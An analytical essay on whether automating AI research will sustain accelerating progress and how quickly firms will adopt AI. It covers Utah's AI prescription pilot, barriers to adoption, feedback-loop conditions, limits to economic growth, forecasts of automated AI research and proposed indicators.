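Some of the slower barriers have still appeared. Willison quotes findings from the consultancy Thoughtworks, which worries that mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom may lack the fundamentals they now need. These engineers make up most of the industry, they are hard to retrain, and no organisation has found a solution.

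### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Medicine has many more rules, but a state can relax them in steps. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

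Under Utah's plan, a doctor approves every prescription the AI writes for the first 100 patients, reviews its decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, either the person will approve things without properly checking them or a less careful competitor will win. They recommend audits and monitoring instead, and Utah's plan moves in that direction as the evidence grows.

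The plan clearly favors better AI, since the state has little reason to stop if the AI makes few mistakes in the first two stages. The pace depends on the number of patients. Nolla would reach the final stage in less than a month with 20 patients a day, and in more than eight months with two a day.

If doctors found no serious errors among 500 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. A state that wanted to go further would need many more patients, or a way to compare the AI with doctors, who also make mistakes.

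The pilot also needed politicians and officials who were willing to try it. Better AI might make such a pilot easier to justify, but other states would not have to follow Utah. A company that wants to prescribe nationwide may have to make its case in many states.

### Engineers who install AI for customers

AI companies now send their own engineers to help customers use their models. In one project, OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers" worked with the farm machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how to apply pesticide. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies are reluctantly accepting that they must do the hard work of adoption and cannot count on superintelligence to remove the barriers.

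The engineers are evidence that today's models need people to install them, but weaker evidence that future models will. A company that expected to have a drop-in worker in two years would still want John Deere's business now. Its engineers would learn what goes wrong when real customers use its models, which could help it build that worker.

We could learn more from how the engineers' work changes. If models are starting to do the integration, customers of a given size should need fewer engineers, and those engineers should spend less time on databases and more in meetings. If new customers still need as many engineers for as long as earlier ones did, AI is not removing this barrier.

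Sending engineers to set up AI suits large firms, which can pay for them. Large firms employ most American workers, so this could reach much of the workforce while reaching few businesses. A roofing company with eight employees will have to wait for AI that needs no engineers, or for someone to sell a finished product for roofers.

### Barriers that grow as AI improves

Some barriers exist because of what AI can do well. A model that can find serious flaws in software can help a bank fix them or a criminal exploit them. Governments and AI companies may therefore restrict who can use the most capable models.

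In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that limits on what companies may release can deny the public useful technology to stop a few bad actors. They also doubt that such limits would work for long, because determined rivals can match the best models within months. A firm without access to the newest model might therefore only have to wait until a similar one became available elsewhere, unless governments restricted that one too.

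For most office work, this would be a small loss, since an accountant does not need an AI that can break into computers. But a single general model often has both office skills and dangerous ones. A company could add filters that block dangerous requests, but these might also block legitimate requests from security firms and drug researchers.

Lawmakers can also respond to AI abilities that are merely unsettling. Patel told Amodei about a bill in Tennessee that would make it a crime to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support. Nobody would have proposed it when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. Amodei thought the bill was foolish and said the vast majority of such proposals never pass, but Patel feared a patchwork of state laws could block many of AI's benefits.

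Faster progress can make approval less useful. If a regulator takes 14 months to approve a particular model, that model is 14 months old when the firm can first use it. If AI improves twice as fast, the model will be as far behind the best models as a 28-month-old model was at the old pace. The firm still gets better AI than it would have had at the old pace, but it has more reason to seek approval for a newer model, which starts the process again. Regulators could avoid this by approving a method of testing instead of a single model.

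The table below groups the main barriers by how more capable AI would probably affect them. The grouping is a judgement, and a barrier could move to another group if, for example, a state changed its licensing rules.

| Barrier | Effect of more capable AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors in low-stakes work | Removes it | Checking stops paying once errors are rare and cheap |
| No connection to the firm's software | Removes it | AI can use the same programs as staff or write the connections |
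| Missing knowledge of the firm | Removes most of it | AI can read what the firm has written down, but must learn the rest on the job |
| Messy data and old systems | Shortens it | AI can do the technical work, but people control access |
| Supervision of high-stakes work | Shortens it | Errors fall, but proof that they are rare takes many cases |
| Contracts and purchasing | Shortens it | AI can draft and compare documents, but both sides still have to agree |
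| Redesigned jobs and retraining | Shortens it | AI that works like a colleague asks less of staff |
| Regulatory approval | Shortens part of it | AI can prepare and read applications, but some evidence takes time |
| Laws that require a licensed person | Largely independent | The law asks who did the work, however good the work is |
| Time that judges and customers take to decide | Largely independent | People can read only so much, and AI may give them more to read |
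| Poor management and internal resistance | Largely independent | Managers have to want the change, unless a new firm replaces theirs |
| Restrictions on dangerous models | Raises it | More ability means more scope for misuse |
| Laws against unsettling uses | Raises it | AI has to be good at something before people want to ban it |
| Approval of one model at a time | Raises it | Approved models fall behind the best ones more quickly |

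## Does the loop depend on commercial adoption, and would it raise output?

AI companies can keep the feedback loop going for a few years without much commercial adoption, as long as investors pay for the chips, but after that they need customers. Wide adoption would raise national output, but the work AI cannot do would limit the gain. US growth and productivity figures for late 2026 are consistent with both modest and extreme forecasts.

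### The loop that runs through money

In the economic loop, an AI company uses revenue from better models to buy chips and data for the next ones, so the loop depends on whether firms decide to use AI. The estimate that the research loop has a little over half the strength it needs excludes the economic loop, because it assumes that the company stops adding people and chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out how to combine such loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI and find that progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

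- In the research loop, better models help to find better algorithms. Its strength is about 0.56.
- In the training loop, better models bring in money, which buys training compute and data. This would work even if nobody found a better algorithm.
- In the budget loop, better models bring in money for more experiments and more AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

If we leave out data, whose effect is hard to measure, the condition in the earlier notation is

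r × e × c + y × c + y × c × r × s > 1

Here y is how much a company's budget grows when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and s is the share of research spending that goes on compute. Nobody has a good estimate of y. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, so s might be two-thirds. With that rough value, the condition becomes 0.56 + 10.8y > 1, so each ECI point must increase the company's budget by about 4%.

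AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, models gain about 17 ECI points. If better models caused all the revenue growth and budgets grew at the same rate, each point brought in 6% to 7% more money. The three loops then add up to about 1.26. If better models caused only half the revenue growth, the total is 0.91. The other half could easily have come from firms still catching up with what older models could do. The economic loops might therefore carry AI progress past the threshold, but we can't tell from the data whether they do.

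They would also carry it there slowly, because this loop has a much longer generation time, in Ord's term, than a software-only loop.

### What slow adoption would do to the loop

Slow adoption means a low y. If y were zero, only the research loop would be left. A company could in principle keep accelerating without new customers if its research loop were above 1, but at 0.56 it would slow down once it could not buy more chips. AI progress therefore depends most on commercial adoption if the research loop is weak.

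The adoption does not have to be broad. Cunningham and colleagues say the same condition applies whether the money is a country's output or one AI company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the company version is already happening. Heavy use by software firms may therefore be enough to pay for the chips.

But narrow adoption may lead mainly to narrow progress. Programmers' subscriptions buy chips that can train any kind of model, but the records programmers produce are mostly about programming. An insurer that never lets an AI handle a claim gives the AI company neither money nor examples of what went wrong. If Tom Reed is right that missing records keep AI from learning most jobs, slow adoption would hold back commercial skills even while the research loop sped up.

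### Investors can pay before customers do

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, funds most of the leading AI companies' spending. The relevant y is therefore the extra money a better model brings in from both customers and investors. Investors buy a share of future profits, so they may pay for a model's improvement years before ordinary firms have reorganised to use it.

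Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and spends $30 billion. If its revenue triples every year and its costs double, investors have to cover $20 billion in the first year, $30 billion in the second and $30 billion in the third. In the fourth year the company earns $270 billion, spends $240 billion and no longer needs investors' money. If revenue only doubles each year, the shortfall starts at $20 billion and doubles every year too, so investors have put in $300 billion after four years and the company still needs more.

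For the first year or two, investors can hardly tell these cases apart. A convincing benchmark result might persuade them to keep funding the company, so their expectations can finance it in place of sales. But the amounts soon become so large that a modest loss of confidence would leave the company unable to pay for its next data centre, even if its research were going well. Dario Amodei fears that Anthropic could go bankrupt in this way if growth came a year late.

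Slow adoption is therefore a greater threat to the loop later than it is now. Some of the largest builders of data centres can fund them with profits from older businesses such as advertising and cloud computing, so they can wait longer for adoption than a company that sells only AI.

### Selling computing power or keeping it

An AI company can use a chip to answer customers' questions or to do research, but not both at once. Suppose a company uses 40,000 chips for research, and a chip that serves customers earns half its purchase price in a year. If the company moves 20,000 chips from research to customers for two years, it earns enough to buy 20,000 more. It can then use 60,000 chips for research, 50% more than before, but it has only 20,000 doing research during those two years.

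This trade-off is attractive to a company that expects steady progress, but much less so to one that thinks a competitor will automate its own research within 18 months. A strong belief in recursive self-improvement could therefore lead a company to neglect its customers or reserve its best models for its own staff, delaying the commercial benefits.

When demand is weak, the company can use more of its chips for research without losing many sales. Slow adoption could therefore speed up research for a while, provided investors kept funding the company. A sudden rush of customers would slow research until the company could get more chips.

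### Chips, power and sites

Money can buy more computing power only if someone can make the chips and connect them to electricity. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would grow about 380-fold in five years.

Electricity supply will grow far more slowly. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* that the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. More efficient chips will make up some of the difference between a doubling of electricity and a 380-fold rise in computing power,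 but probably not all of it, so growth in computing power would have to slow.

The agency blames delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them. When AI companies compete for the same few sites and chips, part of any extra spending only raises prices. The condition above assumes that a company can double its chips by doubling its budget, so shortages would weaken both the training loop and the budget loop, even if customer demand were strong.

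AI might eventually ease the shortages by designing better chips and running the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress once AI had taken over the research, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because returns have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere. But these physical loops need factories and power stations, so they could matter enormously in the 2030s while doing little for a business in 2028.

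### Why free work would not make output unlimited

Even if funding continues and AI spreads widely, growth might still be slow. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in 2017 that the reason could be Baumol's cost disease, in which work whose productivity barely rises takes up a growing share of spending. For example, as food and manufactured goods became cheap, people spent more of their income on health care and education.

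In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links". We have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but our productivity has not risen in proportion. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

How much weak links hold back output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution used earlier for researchers and compute, here applied to different kinds of work. If it is below 1, every kind of work is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens when AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while the output of all the others stays the same:

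new output / old output = (1 / (1 − share of costs))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If the free tasks made up 20% of costs and σ is 0.5, output rises to 1/0.8, or 1.25 times its old level. Most of this gain comes early, since doing ten times as much of those tasks raises output by 22%. At this value of σ, the calculation is the same as Amdahl's law, with the untouched 80% of the economy in place of the untouched hours of a job.

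The gain is limited whether or not the people and machines that used to do the free tasks move to other work. The 25% figure applies if they all sit idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would have 1.25 times as many inputs, and output would rise by 56% (1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56). But that would require workers such as accountants to become nurses or electricians, which takes years.

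The result depends heavily on σ:

| Tasks that become free | Share of costs | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| The example above | 20% | +8% | +25% | +95% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | +14% | +50% | +238% |

If σ were 1 or more, the gain would be infinite even for software. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of about 19% from free cognitive work. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates fall both below and above 1.

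Firms could adopt AI widely while national output rose only a little. If software became free, practically every firm would use more of it, and many would change how they worked. But output would rise by only about 2%, because software is a small part of the economy. Even if AI overcomes the barriers to adoption within years, economic growth could therefore remain ordinary.

### The case for explosive growth

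Economists usually define explosive growth as about ten times the rates common in rich countries today, as Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* does. That would be 20% or more a year.

The argument for it is that a country cannot quickly increase its number of human workers, but it can build more chips to run AI workers. If AI does enough of the work, each dollar spent on AI workers eventually produces more than a dollar of output, some of which buys more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues calculate that long-run growth doubles once AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector, including research, and becomes explosive at 13%. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere produces infinite output within six years.

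The infinity isn't literal, but a more important weakness is that the 13% threshold assumes a σ of 1. Each doubling of AI workers then raises output by the same percentage, and the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues say they believe such bottlenecks are important. With bottlenecks, each doubling raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate.

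In their history of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because they spread to more kinds of work. An AI that became superhuman at programming but did not spread to other jobs would resemble this scenario, unlike one that kept moving into new jobs.

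Jones and Tonetti use this history to simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been otherwise. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030, and output becomes infinite around 2060, but only when AI takes over the last tasks that people do.

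Their measure of past automation is shaky. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even their fastest case, with growth of 13% by 2040, is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by then. The two sides disagree about how soon AI can do nearly everything, and a model based on the past cannot settle that.

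Faster AI research would not be enough to raise output much without wider use of AI. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all the growth comes from firms using AI. AI's help with research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research also involves physical work. They consider that figure a lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

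### What the US figures can show

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. This is about twice the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet.

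One fast quarter is weak evidence of a break with that record, and part of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. National accounts count a data centre as investment when a company builds it, even if its models never find a profitable use. Business investment driven by the AI build-out was one reason the government revised its estimate upwards, and consumer spending was another. AI investment was also adding to growth a year earlier. According to *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026), investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before, and growth would have been markedly weaker without AI.

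Productivity is a better sign of whether AI helps the firms that use it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% in a year, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. The pace of AI research at Anthropic roughly doubled over much the same period, so faster AI research has not yet produced faster growth in national productivity.

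Many who predict explosive growth do not expect the effect to be visible yet, so its absence so far does not count heavily against their view. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, compare three paths to 2030. GDP ends up 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, in which the economy is growing by 15% a year and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Almost all the difference between the paths appears after 2027.

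Productivity growth in 2026 should therefore look ordinary in all three scenarios. The modest scenario would be hard to detect even later, because it adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, and productivity figures often move by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. Firms that are still reorganising may also look less productive than they are, as in the J-curve. The figures do rule out a large gain so far, which fits the surveys in which most firms report no effect.

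## How soon do forecasters expect it, and what evidence would show who is right?

Many people who follow AI research closely expect AI to take over most or all of that research in 2027 or 2028. There are almost no comparable forecasts of when businesses will adopt the resulting AI. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, which is a reason to take the early dates seriously. However, most of the data that would test those dates is internal to AI companies.

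### Dates for automated research

Forecasts that sound alike often concern different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028 a person will probably be able to tell an AI to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. OpenAI also gives 2028, but as a target for its own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that date in 2025.

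METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about the pace of progress instead. It asked whether effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would start to grow three times as fast.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

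| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor without help | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Judgement of trends |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | Extended time-horizon trend |
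| Experts in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 | Median answer |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8% by 2029 | Median answer |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Several extrapolations and a model |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The same, plus judgement |

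The mid-2028 forecast depends on the time horizon continuing to double every 3.6 months, as it has recently. At that pace, it would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 1,100 hours by mid-2028, or six to seven months of full-time work. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only about 180 hours, or a little over a month. Even at the faster pace, the AI would fail at about half of 1,100-hour tasks, so a company could not yet hand over every project of that length.

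Lifland and colleagues used several methods. The simplest assumes that "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, keeps improving at its recent rate, without further acceleration, and gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on a few measurements from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

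Their full model gives an even earlier median, February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate of the current speedup. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Keeping only the few matching simulations is a reasonable way to use new data if the model is sound. But such a big surprise could also mean the model is wrong, and the forecasters have not settled on an explanation.

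These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. If an event has a 50% chance without such a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, its overall chance is about 38%. Politics can slow AI down even without an agreement between companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

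### From superhuman researcher to superhuman everything

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects mainly to the second of the two dates, pointing out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone, so any evidence of faster research brings both dates forward. People who expect a long wait usually think this step depends on things outside the laboratory, such as data from other kinds of work, so METR's finding gives them no reason to change their minds.

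This objection is strong because Lifland and colleagues could be right about AI research in 2027 and still be years too early about accounting or law.

Tom Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Some of the recent speedup may have come from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Ajeya Cotra's most extreme date depends on the acceleration continuing. Cotra calculates that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

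### Few forecasts reach the office

None of the forecasts in the table gives a date by which firms will use AI for most of the work it can do. Before using even an AI that "can automate all white-collar work", one firm might need a regulator's approval and another might need a new database. A company could also meet Clark's definition without selling the AI to anyone.

The AI Futures Project uses AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when AI will replace those companies' programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. A few heavy users could account for such growth, so it is weak evidence of how far AI will spread.

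Economists have mostly produced scenarios, such as the three paths to 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, rather than forecasts. Firms' own expectations are the closest thing to a forecast of adoption, but the Census survey covers those expectations only for the next six months.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over three years, which is hard to reconcile with AI doing most office work by 2030. But few of them probably had a superhuman AI researcher in mind when they answered.

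### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that their six-month predictions would have been quite accurate if given six to 18 months to come true.

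If longer predictions slip in the same proportion, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This adjustment is crude, because a goal 18 months away may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, but it shows how a company's date could be too early without being absurd.

The 8% from METR's superforecasters also looks low now. ECI scores have risen in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so the doubled pace of Anthropic's scores implies that its effective compute is growing about twice as fast as before. That is halfway from the old rate to the threefold rate the superforecasters were asked about, though only at one company.

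Forecasters who expected fast progress have made mistakes too. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI companies automating coding and then reaching superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%.

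Ryan Greenblatt was also disappointed by AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

Many forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before full automation. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report in November, the group moved its dates earlier once more.

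METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt's prediction of a small speedup also looks too low, though its upper end is within the range METR considers plausible.

The early-2026 analysis *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. In November, time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

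Cotra may have abandoned a fairly good forecast too soon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, and the same models might have scored higher on the old ones.

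These forecasters seem to react strongly to the last few months. They moved their dates later after a slow 2025 and earlier after a fast 2026, so another change of direction in 2027 would not be surprising. It is reasonable to respond to evidence, but a date that moves by a year or more within months is too imprecise to plan a business around.

Forecasts of AI's commercial effects have tended to be too optimistic, while forecasts of research progress have tended to be too cautious. Firms, for example, initially overestimated their own AI use and job cuts. Someone correcting AI forecasts for past errors should therefore move the research dates earlier, but not the adoption dates.

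### What AI companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues list three main gaps in the data on research: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI, and how much AI itself contributes to new advances.

**Spending shares** matter because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by what the company spends on each:

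growth in effort = (staff share × staff growth) + (experiment share × experiment growth) + (AI share × AI growth)

The growth rates are logarithmic. Suppose staff and experiments both triple while the compute that runs AI researchers grows 100-fold. Total effort grows 3.1-fold if running AI takes 1% of the budget, and 4.3-fold if it takes 10%. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same period, r would be about 0.97 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. A larger AI share therefore lowers r, but it also raises e, the gain in research effort from a better model. These are two of the three terms in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and the AI share that affects both is unpublished.

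A company could find out whether compute is the bottleneck by asking its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Randomly varying how much of each teams get would be more reliable but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that varying AI labour instead of human labour could make the experiment cheaper.

Figures on experiments would also help settle a dispute about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments, as opposed to training, is a likely cause. If it is, AI caused less of the acceleration than METR attributed to it, and the feedback loop is weaker than the doubled pace implies.

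Randomised trials could show whether people still contribute much to research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and mixed teams of people and AI on the same tasks. As long as mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing. If that advantage disappeared across realistic projects, a superhuman AI researcher would be close. Such trials need skilled and expensive participants, and the choice of tasks can determine the result, because well-defined tasks favour AI alone and ambiguous ones favour mixed teams.

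AI's share of technical advances, weighted by importance, would be a better measure than its share of the work. The weighting matters because AI might find nine improvements that each cut training compute by 1%, while a person finds one that cuts it by 20%. AI would then have made 90% of the advances but contributed less than a third of the total reduction.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe 14 measures, including several of how well people supervise automated research. Three of the easiest to collect are the number of researchers, the division of compute between activities, and the capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share would also rise if a company bought more chips for its human researchers' experiments, so it is informative only alongside the other two.

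Companies have a commercial reason to keep these numbers secret, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment showed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Chan and colleagues also say that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover AI used inside the companies or do not specify what to report.

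Outsiders can also look for the results of faster research. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Companies cannot redact such records, but a rise in discoveries might come from people using AI more widely rather than from AI improving faster.

### What to measure in ordinary firms

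Adoption surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI. Cunningham and colleagues want data on which tasks firms use it for, linked to what those firms produce. Four more specific measures would test whether better AI removes the barriers to adoption.

Researchers could measure how long it takes, after a model first does a task well enough, for half of a fixed group of firms to use AI for that task every week. If a model can first settle simple insurance claims in January 2027 and half the insurers use AI for this every week by January 2029, the lag is 24 months. Better AI should shorten the lag for later tasks. The count has to start with the first capable model, because restarting it with each new release would make adoption look faster.

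The time people spend supervising AI on each task would be useful evidence. An insurer, for example, could record how many minutes its staff spend checking each claim and how many errors still reach customers. If checking time falls from ten minutes to two and errors stay the same, AI has removed much of the barrier that supervision poses to adoption. If checking time falls but errors rise, the staff may only have become careless.

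**Integration work** is measured as the number of weeks engineers need to connect AI to the systems of a firm of a given size. The count should include the time of the firm's own staff as well as the work the supplier bills for, or it will seem to fall when the supplier passes work to its customer.

**Results in regulated and unregulated sectors.** A fair test of whether the law is the main barrier would compare AI use for the same task under different rules, such as acne prescriptions in Utah and in states that still require a doctor. If AI keeps improving and the gap in use between the states keeps growing, the law is the main barrier. Comparing whole industries would be misleading. Finance is heavily regulated, yet its employees use AI more than those in most industries. Its work is mostly digital, and an employee can use AI to draft a report without letting it approve a loan.

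### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

In the table below, optimists expect the feedback loop to sustain itself and better AI to remove most barriers to adoption, while sceptics expect neither. Only Benjamin Todd's entry is a forecaster's own prediction. He extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that its research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027, as Mowshowitz reports. The other entries are inferred from each side's arguments or from past trends, and the numbers are rough.

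| Indicator and latest value | Optimists, end of 2027 | Optimists, end of 2028 | Sceptics, end of 2027 | Sceptics, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress (about twice the old rate) | Over 3 times (inferred) | Approaching 10 times (inferred) | About twice (inferred) | Twice or less (inferred) |
| Anthropic research that Claude leads (26%) | Nearly all (Todd's own) | Nearly all (inferred) | Under half (inferred) | Well short of all (inferred) |
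| Freelance projects completed on the Remote Labor Index (15.8%) | Over half (inferred) | Nearly all (inferred) | Under a third (inferred) | Under half (inferred) |
| US businesses using AI (25%) | Over 35% (inferred) | Over half (inferred) | About 32% (inferred) | About 39% (inferred) |
| Time spent checking AI's routine work (no national figure) | Falls by half (inferred) | Close to zero in low-stakes work (inferred) | Falls slightly (inferred) | Falls by half, but only in low-stakes work (inferred) |

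The research indicators should be the first to show which side is right. If Claude still leads less than half of Anthropic's research at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's latest dates will almost certainly have been too early. If Claude leads nearly all of it and research is still only twice as fast as before, full automation will have come without the acceleration optimists expect.

Adoption will take longer to judge, because firms are still catching up with what older models can do. A rise to 35% of businesses using AI by the end of 2027 would be only slightly above the past trend. It will be most useful to compare the Remote Labor Index with the measures of use. If AI can complete most of the index's freelance projects by 2028 but firms adopt it no faster than before, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that the main barriers lie outside the technology. If use rises soon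 after ability does, Dwarkesh Patel will have been right that firms were mostly waiting for better AI. If research accelerates but the Remote Labor Index barely moves, the gains will have been narrow, and the dispute over adoption will remain open.
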